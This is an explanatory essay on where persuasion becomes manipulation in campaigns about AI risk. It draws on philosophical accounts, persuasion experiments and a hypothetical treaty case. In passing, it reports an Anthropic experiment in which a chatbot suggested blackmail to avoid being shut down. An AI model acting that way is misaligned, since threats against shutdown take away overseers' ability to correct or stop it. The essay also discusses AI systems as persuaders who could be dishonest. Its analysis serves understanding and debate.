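# Framing, tailoring and emotional appeal in AI risk persuasion campaigns

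## What AI risk campaigns do and why their methods are disputed

An AI risk campaign is an organised effort to change what the public or officials believe or do about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Campaigners publish open letters, advertise, pay video creators, collect signatures, brief legislators and spend money on elections. The term covers groups that want governments to restrict AI and groups that think those campaigners overstate the danger. Both practise persuasion, which is communication that aims to move a person towards a conclusion the speaker chose in advance, by fair or unfair means. Most disputes over their methods are about when fair persuasion becomes manipulation, and philosophers disagree about where to draw that line.

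### What the campaigns warn of

Campaigners warn that AI will take people's jobs, that chatbots harm children, and that criminals and hostile states will misuse AI. They also warn that people will lose control of very capable systems, and that this could end in human extinction. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as labour market disruption. According to the report, some of these harms are already happening, while others remain uncertain but could be severe.

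Experts disagree most about the worst outcomes. The British campaign group ControlAI says in the headline of its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, that top experts rank the extinction risk with nuclear war. In a petition to Congress, the American environmental group Food & Water Watch cites "top AI scientists" as putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 10%. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, says that most experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species, though it cites no survey. These statements can all be true, because somebody can deny that the danger is imminent and still put it at 10% over a few decades, and the "top" scientists may be a minority.

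The numbers also measure different things. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he expected humanity to lose 10 to 20% of its potential to AI misalignment. That figure is an average over good and bad futures, so a 20% chance of losing half of that potential would count as 10%. A campaigner who quoted it as a 10% chance that everyone dies would be misreporting him.

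### Who campaigns, and for what

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, meaning AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, and says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a similar prohibition until development has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can proceed safely. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names among the first signatories the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that there are bills in both the United States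 and the United Kingdom to prohibit superintelligent AI. Food & Water Watch's petition supports the American bill, which is from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

Other groups on this side want milder measures. Public First, a network of super PACs with the AI company Anthropic as a major backer, favours stronger safeguards. Super PACs are American committees that may spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

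Public First's main opponent is Leading the Future, another super PAC network. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) dates Leading the Future to August 2025 and describes Public First as a response set up some months later. Both networks receive AI money, so the division is not neatly between industry and its critics.

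Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, with about $50 million. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) describes the nonprofit's plan to defend data centres, the buildings that house AI hardware, through advertising and local organising in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

### Four techniques, and the complaints about them

*Selective emphasis* means stressing some true facts or risks and playing down or omitting others. For example, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) advises campaigners who fear a catastrophe to talk about jobs and children instead, because extinction was the weakest theme in its test of messages on 1,063 people.

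An *emotional appeal* is a message that works at least partly by arousing a feeling such as fear, hope or anger. According to International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, a campaign linked to Build American AI encouraged influencers to describe China's progress in AI as a threat to American jobs, privacy and security.

*Tailoring* means changing a message to suit one person's traits, values or existing opinions, as when a campaigner talks to a retired officer about national security and to a schoolteacher about her pupils. *Microtargeting* means using personal data to choose who receives which message. For example, a campaign might buy shopping records, infer which households have small children, and show only those households an advertisement about chatbots and self-harm. The two often go together, but a campaigner can tailor a conversation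 to someone she has just met, and a campaign can microtarget an advertisement without changing its wording to suit the people who see it.

Each side objects to the other's use of these techniques. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told a gathering of creators that his video about an Anthropic experiment flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". It then drew 10 million views. In the experiment, a chatbot had suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz based the new title on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. He said that stories of AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". The new title wasn't simply a lie, but it attracted viewers by being more frightening, and a person who sees only the title may well picture a real killing rather than a laboratory test. Industry figures say such alarming messages have consequences.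 Chris Lehane of OpenAI was among those who blamed "doomer" rhetoric after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Complaints about the industry's campaigns are more often about concealment. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from a hostile advocacy group, repeats a WIRED investigation into Build American AI and accuses the nonprofit of placing undisclosed advertisements with influencers whose followers lean left. Choosing influencers for their audiences is less precise than microtargeting, since the campaign needs no data on individual followers. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* investigates posts on X and concludes that more than 80 influencers probably took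 money to promote pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers", and that most of the posts did not disclose any payment.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, argues that public distrust of AI is the product of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors, as Fortune (2025) reported. Donors have clearly paid for a good deal of campaigning, but budgets and audience figures can't settle whether it caused the distrust. For example, one video that ControlAI paid for drew 1.6 million views, but that figure only counts how many times people started the video and doesn't measure what they thought afterwards.

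### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers usually measure persuasion with a randomised experiment. Suppose they recruit 2,000 people and toss a coin to decide whether each person watches a video in favour of an AI treaty or a video of the same length about gardening. Everyone then rates their support for the treaty from 0 to 100. If the treaty group averages 46 and the gardening group (the control group) averages 41, the persuasive effect is 5 points.

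Random assignment is needed because people who choose to watch a video about AI danger were probably already worried, so comparing them with non-viewers would credit the video with opinions they already held. A control group is needed too, since opinions change anyway, with the news or just from answering the same question twice. The method measures an average effect, so a five-point change could mean that everyone moved by five points, or that one person in ten moved by fifty and the rest didn't move.

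*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered American voters in which 58% opposed letting companies build superintelligent AI. The poll measures opinion at one moment. It doesn't show how much any campaign contributed to that opinion, or how many of the 58% would act on it.

The gap between a stated opinion and an action turns out to be wide. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant was paired at random with one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The treatment group then had a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI model under instructions to get them to sign, while the control group chatted with an AI about something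 neutral. To count as a signatory a person had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address and submit the form. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. (These are shares of people, so they aren't comparable with points on an opinion scale.)

The experiments also measured how far participants supported the petitions. The versions of the conversation that shifted opinion most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. With so few versions to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate link. But the effects on opinion were concentrated among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and the effects on signing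 among people who already had, which also suggests that changing someone's mind is a different task from getting a sympathiser to act. Participants were paid to sit through the conversation, and signing a petition takes little effort, so these results don't show that a chatbot could get people to do something hard.

### AI as the persuader

As that experiment suggests, AI is both what campaigners warn about and a possible campaigner. Some people who expect catastrophe by default have put hope in AI as a campaigner.

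The idea came up in an argument over "pivotal acts", single decisive actions by which the developers of a safe and very powerful AI would prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. In some versions, the developers would forcibly shut down every rival project. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* argues that this plan is badly reasoned and harms the institutions that adopt it. Christiano also thought the search for one decisive act was misguided. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, he wrote that aligned AI systems, roughly those that do what people intend, could shorten the dangerous period in several ordinary ways, including by "convincingly demonstrating the risk posed by unaligned AI".

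Christiano does not say who should be convinced, or of what policy. Governments are the natural audience, since he later argues that ordinary policy influence is a better bet than having a laboratory impose its will by force. But he grants that the world might respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone agreed on the danger.

"Demonstrating" could mean two things here. An AI system might help design an experiment in which another system visibly misbehaves, and officials could then have their own scientists repeat it. Or it might talk to each official in turn and be extremely persuasive. Participants in the same online debates have imagined a superhuman version of the second approach, in which an AI persuades the world to step back without deceiving anyone or bypassing their consent. But a minister would find a dishonest system just as convincing if it had the same skill.

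### The treaty case

In a hypothetical case, a campaigner puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, while a voter and a legislator each put it at 2%. The campaigner wants both to support a treaty that would halt work on the most capable AI worldwide. The halt would last until the field has, in the terms of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophic risk.

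All three may be reasoning well. Suppose a person should support the treaty when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe, *r* is the share of that chance the treaty would remove, *L* is the loss from a catastrophe, and *C* is the cost of the treaty. If the treaty would halve the risk, and a catastrophe would be 40 times as bad as the treaty's costs, the break-even value of *p* is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 40), or 5%. The campaigner's estimate is above 5%, while the voter's and the legislator's are below it. If a catastrophe would be 200 times as bad, the break-even value falls to 1%, and the voter and the legislator should support the treaty on their existing estimates. The campaigner might therefore try to raise their estimates of the risk, or argue instead about the stakes, the cost, or whether the treaty would work.

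Honestly raising a listener's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 10% takes strong evidence, which a short video seldom contains. A 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49, and a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, so by Bayes' rule the evidence must be about 5.4 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

In the base version, the campaigner is human and sincere, though her 10% estimate may be wrong. She says openly that she is an advocate. She gives the voter and the legislator the same account, including the facts that count against her estimate, and leaves them time to check it. The legislator has staff to check it and a vote that binds other people, while the voter may have only an evening. She also knows a frightening story that would move either of them more than her best evidence does.

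## What separates persuasion from manipulation

The campaigner's frightening story contains no threat and may contain no lie. If telling it is wrong, it falls somewhere between coercion, which leaves a person no reasonable choice, and rational persuasion, which gives her reasons to weigh. Plenty of harmless behaviour falls there too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses the example of dressing up for an interview. The outfit is poor evidence of what the applicant is like on an ordinary day, and he wears it to make an impression, but few people would call that manipulative. Philosophers therefore look for a more specific criterion, and their main proposals are hidden influence, trickery, pressure, and interference with how a person responds to reasons.

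### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator deliberately steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, such as a tendency to follow the crowd. The person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

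Susser and colleagues think it is plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria manager to put healthier food at eye level so that people eat better, because this is meant to work without customers noticing. They don't count a nutrition label as manipulation because, although it also pushes people towards the healthier food, it gives them something to read and think about. Susser and colleagues add that a manipulative method may still be justified if it does enough good.

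The definition also fits undisclosed payments to influencers, though not perfectly. A reader of a post in favour of selling chips to China can tell that the writer wants to convince him, but not that a sponsor paid for the post. The philosopher Radim Bělohrad's version of the account fits this case better, because it requires manipulators to hide their real intentions but not necessarily the influence itself.

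Open manipulation is harder to explain. A child who nags for ice cream hides neither his method nor his aim, but nagging is a standard example of manipulation. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) gives a political example, the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election. It showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voice insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite it as a classic case of political manipulation, but everyone who saw it could tell that it was an attempt to frighten them out of voting for Goldwater.

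Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt or guilt-trip others are usually trying to do it covertly and failing. Once the target notices the influence, she can take it into account when she decides. Their suspicion is plausible for a clumsy guilt trip, but much less so for the child, who wants his parents to notice, or for the Daisy advertisement. A person can also know exactly where her fear came from and still be afraid.

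*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, disputes that manipulation necessarily leads to a loss of autonomy. According to the reply, someone can fall for manipulation and remain fully autonomous, so the claim that a technology robs people of their autonomy needs experimental evidence.

### Trickery

On the trickery account, manipulation depends on the state the manipulator tries to leave people in, whether or not they notice how they got there. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal, and that to manipulate someone is to try to make hers fall short of it. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion does if it doesn't suit the situation. He applied the same idea to attention, which falls short when someone dwells on something less relevant to her choice. Anne Barnhill adds that the shortfall must be of a kind that typically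 doesn't serve the person's own interests, or probably doesn't in the case at hand. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who offers reasons they know are bad, disguised as good ones.

Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello* is the usual example of manipulation. He gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and a jealousy that Desdemona's conduct doesn't justify. Noggle's account also covers true statements that mislead by their prominence. When Drew Spartz retitled his video, a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper became the first thing viewers saw. If viewers focused mostly on that detail when other findings mattered more, their attention was faulty in Noggle's sense, even though the detail was real.

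Another advantage is that the account doesn't condemn every appeal to emotion. A film about texting while driving may frighten people about as much as they should be frightened. On this account, whether the Daisy advertisement was manipulative depends on whether Goldwater really was likely to start a nuclear war. If he was, fear was a reasonable response.

But the ice cream example is a problem here too. The parent who gives in has no false belief and knows that ice cream is no better an idea than it was ten minutes ago. Noggle's more recent answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as unproven, is that the parent makes a different kind of mistake by acting against her own better judgement. That is sometimes true, but a tired parent may be right to judge that half an hour of quiet is worth an ice cream.

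### Pressure

Nagging is easier to understand as pressure, because the child makes it unpleasant to refuse. The medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early account of manipulation as pressure in 1986. They describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it. She could refuse without great difficulty, but it would be awkward and she wants to stay on good terms with him, so she agrees. They call this manipulation rather than persuasion or coercion.

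Pressure matters in politics because it requires no deception. Suppose a super PAC reminds a legislator how much it spent to defeat one of her colleagues. The reminder may be entirely true, and its purpose is obvious. She learns that the PAC may try to defeat her too if she votes against its wishes, but nothing about whether the bill is good.

Iago is a counterexample to the view that manipulation is pressure, since he does nothing to make refusal harder and in fact makes Othello think that nobody is asking him for anything. Most writers who discuss pressure accept this and claim only that some manipulation is pressure. Several philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. That covers more cases than either account alone, but it doesn't explain why people use one word for two such different things.

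### Interference with reasons

Massimo Renzo's account is meant to be more general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with another person's efforts to respond to her own reasons for action. As a result, she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes officials who want a law that would tighten their grip on power and enrich their patrons. They first frighten the public through a compliant press, then present the law as a security measure. It passes with little opposition because frightened citizens give too much weight to anything that promises safety and are in no state to ask what else the law would do.

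Gorin himself uses this case as one step in an argument against the idea that manipulators always bypass or damage people's reasoning. He takes one version of the idea after another and finds an example that it doesn't cover:

- Perhaps manipulators bypass reasoning altogether. But a candidate who privately doubts that God exists, and quotes Scripture to win religious voters, needs those voters to reason that he is one of them.
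- Perhaps they actively disturb it, as the officials do. But a doctor can get a patient to refuse a treatment by saying that 10% of patients die, when she would have accepted it on hearing that 90% survive. He has disturbed nothing. He has used a bias that she already had.
- Perhaps they stop people from reaching their own goals, or from doing what they really have good reason to do. But a candidate called Green, who cares only about global warming, could run on whatever policies poll best. She argues for them well, and we may suppose that they are the right policies. Once in office she puts her effort into emissions cuts that most of her voters oppose.

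Gorin concludes that people can manipulate others with good reasons and sound arguments. Manipulators differ from other persuaders in caring whether a reason works but not whether it is good. Michael Klenk also treats this kind of indifference as central to manipulation. In later work, Gorin defined manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

The Green case is weaker than Gorin needs it to be. Her voters would surely have wanted to know that she cared only about emissions, so she did withhold something relevant. His other example is better. An adviser gives you two months of honest, sensible advice so that you will believe an enormous lie at the end, then has to leave the country before telling it. You did well to follow the advice, but if you later read the adviser's diary, you would think he had been manipulating you all along. This is a problem for Renzo's account,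 because you responded to your reasons very well for those two months. A defender of the trickery account might still say that you had one false belief, that your adviser was honest.

It is also hard to tell whether a message has interfered with someone's response to reasons without specifying which reasons matter. A legislator may have a moral reason to support a treaty and a career reason to oppose it, and a message that helps her respond to one may distract her from the other.

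Campaigners who fear extinction but talk about jobs because that message tests better are in roughly Green's position. If they also care about jobs, they are only choosing which of their reasons to mention. If they don't, and would have talked about house prices had that tested better, then on Gorin's view they are manipulating people, even if their arguments about jobs are sound.

No account covers every case, and some philosophers have stopped looking for one that does. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and hiding one's methods, with no sharp boundary. Barnhill has suggested that in practical ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem. That is probably the most useful approach to campaigns, because people can agree that a message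 hides its sponsor and that this is bad, even if they disagree about whether to call it manipulation.

### Whose standard decides what is faulty

Anyone who defines manipulation by false beliefs or bad reasons has to choose a standard for judging them. Mills uses the persuader's own judgement, as Noggle did in 1996. On this view, a persuader manipulates if she tries to give someone a belief she thinks is false or a fear she thinks is excessive. Jason Hanna and others use an objective standard, on which the belief or reason must actually be faulty. Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

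In the treaty case, suppose the campaigner sincerely puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, but the evidence, properly weighed, supports only 2%. If she convinces the voter of the 10% figure, she has given him a faulty belief while trying to give him a correct one. By her own standard, she has made an honest mistake. Under an objective standard with no further conditions, she would be a manipulator, as would everyone who has argued sincerely for something false.

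Now suppose the evidence does support 10%, and a lobbyist who privately thinks AI risk is nonsense talks it up because her client sells monitoring software. She leaves the voter with a better estimate than he had. By the objective standard she has done nothing wrong, and that seems mistaken too.

The persuader's own standard seems better for judging people, and the objective standard for judging a message's effect on its audience. Judging a campaign requires both. Noggle points out that dozens of people may work on a single political advertisement, and it isn't clear whose private opinion of the argument would make the advertisement manipulative. The objective standard avoids this problem, but nobody knows the true chance of an AI catastrophe, so in practice applying it means asking whether the audience ends up believing more than the evidence supports.

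### Dowding's rule

The political theorist Keith Dowding approaches the matter from the other side. He sets out conditions under which persuasion is neither coercive nor manipulative. Noggle gives four of them, which together amount to a rule against using reasons one doesn't accept or emotions one doesn't share:

1. The reasons that convinced the speaker are the reasons she gives the listener.
2. She speaks so that they can find out the truth together, or come to a real agreement, and she is willing to change her own mind.
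3. If she arouses an emotion in the listener, the thing that arouses it also aroused it in her.
4. The emotions that she expresses are genuine.

To meet the third condition, a persuader must feel the emotion for the same reasons he gives his audience. In Noggle's example, a politician fears immigration because immigrants may become citizens and vote for the other party. He makes voters fear it too by describing immigrants as criminals. He shares the voters' fear but fails the condition, because his reason for it differs from the one he gave them.

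The rule gives sensible results for emotional speeches. Churchill's wartime speeches were full of feeling, but few people would call them manipulative. Even the Daisy advertisement would meet the conditions on emotion if its makers themselves feared that Goldwater would start a nuclear war, and feared it for the reasons the advertisement suggested.

Dowding's conditions are sufficient for honest persuasion, so breaking one doesn't prove manipulation. This matters for campaigners, who choose their conclusion in advance and will struggle to meet the requirement to look for the truth together with their audience. The condition about reasons may also be too strict. Suppose a campaigner who cares little about national security tells a retired officer who cares about it a great deal, "This isn't what persuades me, but given what you value, here is why the treaty should appeal to you." She is being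 honest, even though she offers a reason that doesn't move her. She would be dishonest if she let the officer think that it did, or if she didn't believe that the treaty would help security at all.

### Informing and influencing

The US National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) distinguishes messages that inform from messages that influence. Informing people means helping them understand an issue well enough to make choices that suit their own values, while influencing them means moving their beliefs or actions in a particular direction. A famous athlete who tells teenagers not to take heroin may influence them even if they learn nothing about heroin.

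The council arranged techniques along a line from pure information to deception. Choosing which facts to highlight is near the information end, and no short message can avoid it. Framing comes next. In one experiment, people were told about a hypothetical vaccine that would cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. They liked it less when it was described as working in half of cases than when it was described as fully effective against one of two equally common strains, though the benefit was the same. The council placed comparisons with familiar risks, one-sided selections of evidence, and appeals to authority closer to deception. An appeal to authority might quote the scientists who agree and leave out similar scientists who don't. The list also includes appeals to emotion. The same sentence about smoking and emphysema has a different effect when it is shown with a film of a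 dying patient.

The council firmly concluded that informing is always an appropriate aim and deception never is. The committee debated the cases in between at length and decided that it couldn't write explicit rules for them. It did say that influence by public officials is more acceptable if the danger is well established, if it threatens people who didn't choose it, and if the technique stays close to information. The closer a technique comes to deception, the more clearly officials need a legitimate public purpose for it, and a political process should already have judged that purpose worth pursuing. The report's summary adds that officials who want to advocate something unusually strongly should seek approval through the democratic process.

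Two of the council's examples resemble the treaty case. Some American officials tried to get the highest levels of government to support an international treaty to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons after receiving evidence that the chemicals were damaging the ozone layer. The council cites this as a situation in which officials may feel obliged to do more than pass on the latest findings. By contrast, a federal energy agency's San Francisco office distributed 78,000 pamphlets defending the safety of nuclear power in 1976, during a California referendum on it. Congress was outraged, and the agency lost credibility.

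According to the National Research Council, people commonly hold officials to a stricter standard than advocacy groups, private citizens or companies, and the council thought this right because officials hold a public trust. Listeners in a political debate know that each speaker has an interest and don't expect any of them to be unbiased. Judges and legislators often learn a good deal by comparing several messages that are all trying to influence them. This is a fair defence of one-sided advocacy when the listener hears several sides, but a voter who sees only one video gets little benefit from the opponents' videos.

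### For and against persuading the public

Most ethicists who have written on public health messages defend persuasion, according to Brown (2024), who disagrees with them in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*. Rossi and Yudell argued in 2012 that persuasion is acceptable as long as it doesn't coerce or control people. Ruth Faden required that it leave people's understanding intact.

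Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues (2022), in *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*, argue that before health authorities try to persuade the public, they should be confident that the benefits of the behaviour outweigh the harms and that most well-informed people would agree with their justification for persuading. Persuasion, they say, is easier to justify when the risk is greater and the behaviour affects other people more, and harder when there is more uncertainty. Authorities should also publish their reasons and admit what they don't know. A health authority that hides a serious side effect of a vaccine is being manipulative even if the vaccine is well worth having.

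The choice between persuading and informing matters less when the evidence clearly favors one option. The benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine outweigh its harms by so much that an honest summary is itself persuasive. For some women, it isn't clear that the benefits of breast cancer screening outweigh the harms, so a leaflet meant to increase attendance looks very different from one meant to help a woman decide. Oxman and colleagues also describe an odd case within the US government. The Food and Drug Administration made the manufacturers of two influenza drugs state on the label that nobody had proved that the drugs reduced complications, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was free to tell the public that they did, and that they saved lives.

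It is hard to say whether a campaign for an AI treaty would pass the test set by Oxman and colleagues. The potential loss is enormous and would fall on people who had no say, which favours the campaign, but the uncertainty is also very large. Well-informed people disagree about the size of the risk, though they might still agree that a treaty is justified, since even someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% should want one if the catastrophe would be bad enough. Oxman and colleagues wrote for health authorities, so a campaigner, who doesn't hold that kind of office, could reasonably claim a little more freedom to persuade than they allow.

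The opposing rule is only to inform. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, a Cambridge centre that has since closed, had the motto "To inform, not persuade". *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, by Morgan and Fischhoff in Issues in Science and Technology, takes the related position that the decisions the audience has to make determine the topics of risk communication. A voter deciding about the treaty would presumably want to know what it would cost, whether other countries would obey it, and what happens if the fears turn out to be wrong. A campaigner who picks topics by how well they persuade may never address any of these.

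Somebody who follows the Winton rule still has to leave things out. The rule would also effectively ban campaigns, because a group that exists to get a treaty can't be indifferent to whether people want one. It makes more sense for organizations that people consult for an impartial account.

In an emergency the case for persuasion looks stronger, and some people would say that it can justify even outright manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing the location of a bomb. Hardly anyone thinks he acts wrongly on balance, and a common view is that manipulation is presumptively wrong but that a large enough good can outweigh the wrong. The interrogator, however, knows that there is a bomb. A campaigner who thinks AI may kill everyone could easily conclude that her case is the same, but she and the voter she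 wants to persuade disagree about whether the danger exists and how likely it is. If she manipulates him because the stakes are so high, she is using her own estimate of the risk to excuse herself from defending that estimate.

### Persuasion that looks like information

Brown objects that most existing defences of persuasion define it too kindly, as just giving people reasons, which is obviously acceptable. Real persuaders want a particular result, and they get it by choosing which reasons to give. She describes a doctor who is enthusiastic about assistive technology and tells his patient a lot about its advantages but little about its drawbacks. His reasons are real, but the patient still ends up with a distorted picture. Someone who wants to inform also has to choose what to say, but she chooses what the listener would think relevant, given his values, and aims to help him understand.

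She then uses relevance theory, a linguistic theory by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, to ask what a listener is entitled to assume. According to the theory, anyone who claims another person's attention implies that they have something relevant to say, and conversation depends on this. If someone asks whether you are going for a picnic and you reply that it is pouring with rain, they understand that you aren't, because they assume your answer is relevant to the question. In the same way, a patient whose doctor mentions no drawbacks will conclude that there are none worth mentioning. If there are, the doctor has told the patient something false by leaving them out.

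According to Brown, much public health material misleads people by omitting the size of a benefit, which is often small, or by playing down the uncertainty. It may give the total number of deaths from a cancer, which is large and alarming, without telling a woman how much screening would reduce her own chance of dying from it. It may also report benefits and harms on different scales. A leaflet might say that a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25% and carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury. The benefit sounds far larger than the harm, but if the drug reduces heart attacks from 4 in 1,000 people to 3 in 1,000, it prevents one heart attack for every liver injury it causes. An AI campaign could do the same by announcing that a treaty would halve the risk of catastrophe and cost only 1% of national income. For someone who puts the risk at 2%, halving it means a reduction of one percentage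 point.

Brown calls persuasion "sneaky" when it looks like information. The communicator uses neutral language and numbers and tries to seem scientific, so readers expect balance and don't get it. In her view this is wrong because the communicator exploits a cooperative practice while breaking its rules. If enough people did so, nobody could rely on what they read. Health authorities that do this are also likely to lose the public's trust if people find out.

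She considers the reply that many people expect health authorities to be one-sided, as they expect a used-car salesman to praise the car, and accepts that this makes the practice less bad. But some people expect balance, and misleading someone who expects honesty is worse than being candid with someone who expects a sales pitch. So she thinks that when expectations are unclear, the communicator should meet the more demanding ones.

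This mostly doesn't apply to a campaign that openly declares its cause. Brown herself contrasts sneaky persuasion with campaigns that shame drink-drivers, which are at least transparent about their aims. Someone who visits the website of a group called, say, Stop Superintelligence knows not to expect a balanced review there and can look for the other side elsewhere.

That defence has limits. A campaign may have declared its cause somewhere, but not to the person it is persuading. A legislator's assistant may read an openly partisan organisation's "fact sheet" or "briefing" without looking up who wrote it, and viewers who find a campaign video on a science channel expect science. Even readers who expect advocates to choose helpful facts will still assume that the facts are right, and that "scientists say" doesn't mean three scientists out of a hundred. Openness also addresses only Brown's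 complaint, not objections to pressure or to fear out of proportion to the evidence.

### Five questions for any message

These accounts and rules suggest five questions to ask about a campaign message. The questions don't define manipulation, and a message can do badly on one of them and still be defensible.

1. **Sincerity.** Does the campaigner believe what she says, and do the reasons and feelings that she offers move her too?
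2. **Accuracy.** Will the audience's beliefs, feelings and attention fit the evidence better afterwards, taking into account what the message leaves out?
3. **Openness.** Would the message still work if the audience knew who was behind it, what they wanted, and why they had chosen this approach?
4. **Freedom.** Can people say no without paying a price for it, and do they have a real chance to check?
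5. **Justification.** Would most well-informed people accept the reasons for trying to persuade, when the campaigner could simply have informed?

In the base version of the treaty case, the campaigner does well on sincerity, openness and freedom. Accuracy is less certain, since her 10% estimate may be wrong. But she tells the voter and the legislator what counts against it, so they should understand the evidence better even if they never accept her estimate. Justification depends on the stakes and the treaty's drawbacks, as it does for everyone in this debate.

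Suppose instead that she tells the frightening story, and that it describes one family's last day, minute by minute, before an AI system kills everyone. She should first ask whether the story is what worried her. If she reached her estimate of 10% by reading technical papers, and the story has never affected it, she is offering the voter a reason that she doesn't accept herself.

Even if the story did frighten her, it could still make the voter's beliefs less accurate. Anybody can write a story like this whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so it is hardly evidence at all, and his estimate of the probability should stay at 2%. If it rises to 10%, the story has misled him. But the story might legitimately change how bad he thinks a catastrophe would be. He may never have thought seriously about what it would mean for everyone to die, and on reflection find it far worse than he had assumed.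 He could then support the treaty without raising his estimate, and the story would have helped him understand his own values.

Whether a made-up story about an AI catastrophe is manipulative depends a good deal on how the campaigner tells it. She could say, "This is made up. It isn't evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but I want you to think about how bad one would be." If the story persuades people only when she leaves that out, she has a good reason not to use it.

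The legislator can ask her staff about the story, and they will probably tell her that it proves nothing about the odds. The voter has one evening and nobody to ask, so the campaigner has to be more careful with him, although his vote matters far less. If the legislator retells the story to her constituents, she will be doing it as a public official, under the stricter standard that the 1989 report describes.

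## Choosing which risks and facts to stress

Communication researchers use the word *framing* for two easily confused practices. In equivalence framing, a speaker puts the same fact in different words, such as by describing a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as a 90% chance that it doesn't. In emphasis framing, the speaker talks about different facts, such as lost jobs instead of extinction. A listener who hears one version can work out the other only in equivalence framing, because a speech about jobs doesn't reveal what the speaker thinks about extinction.

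Campaigners practise selective emphasis when they stress one risk over another, or some details of an event over others. This differs ethically from slanted wording, which a listener can undo by restating the fact to himself, if he thinks to do so. Selective emphasis leaves him without information that he can't supply by thinking harder.

### The same facts in different words

The vaccine experiment in the 1989 report on risk communication shows that wording can change how people judge a number. Arguments about wording in AI are more often about verbs. Critics complain that describing AI systems as thinking or deciding makes them sound more capable than they are. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language affects readers.

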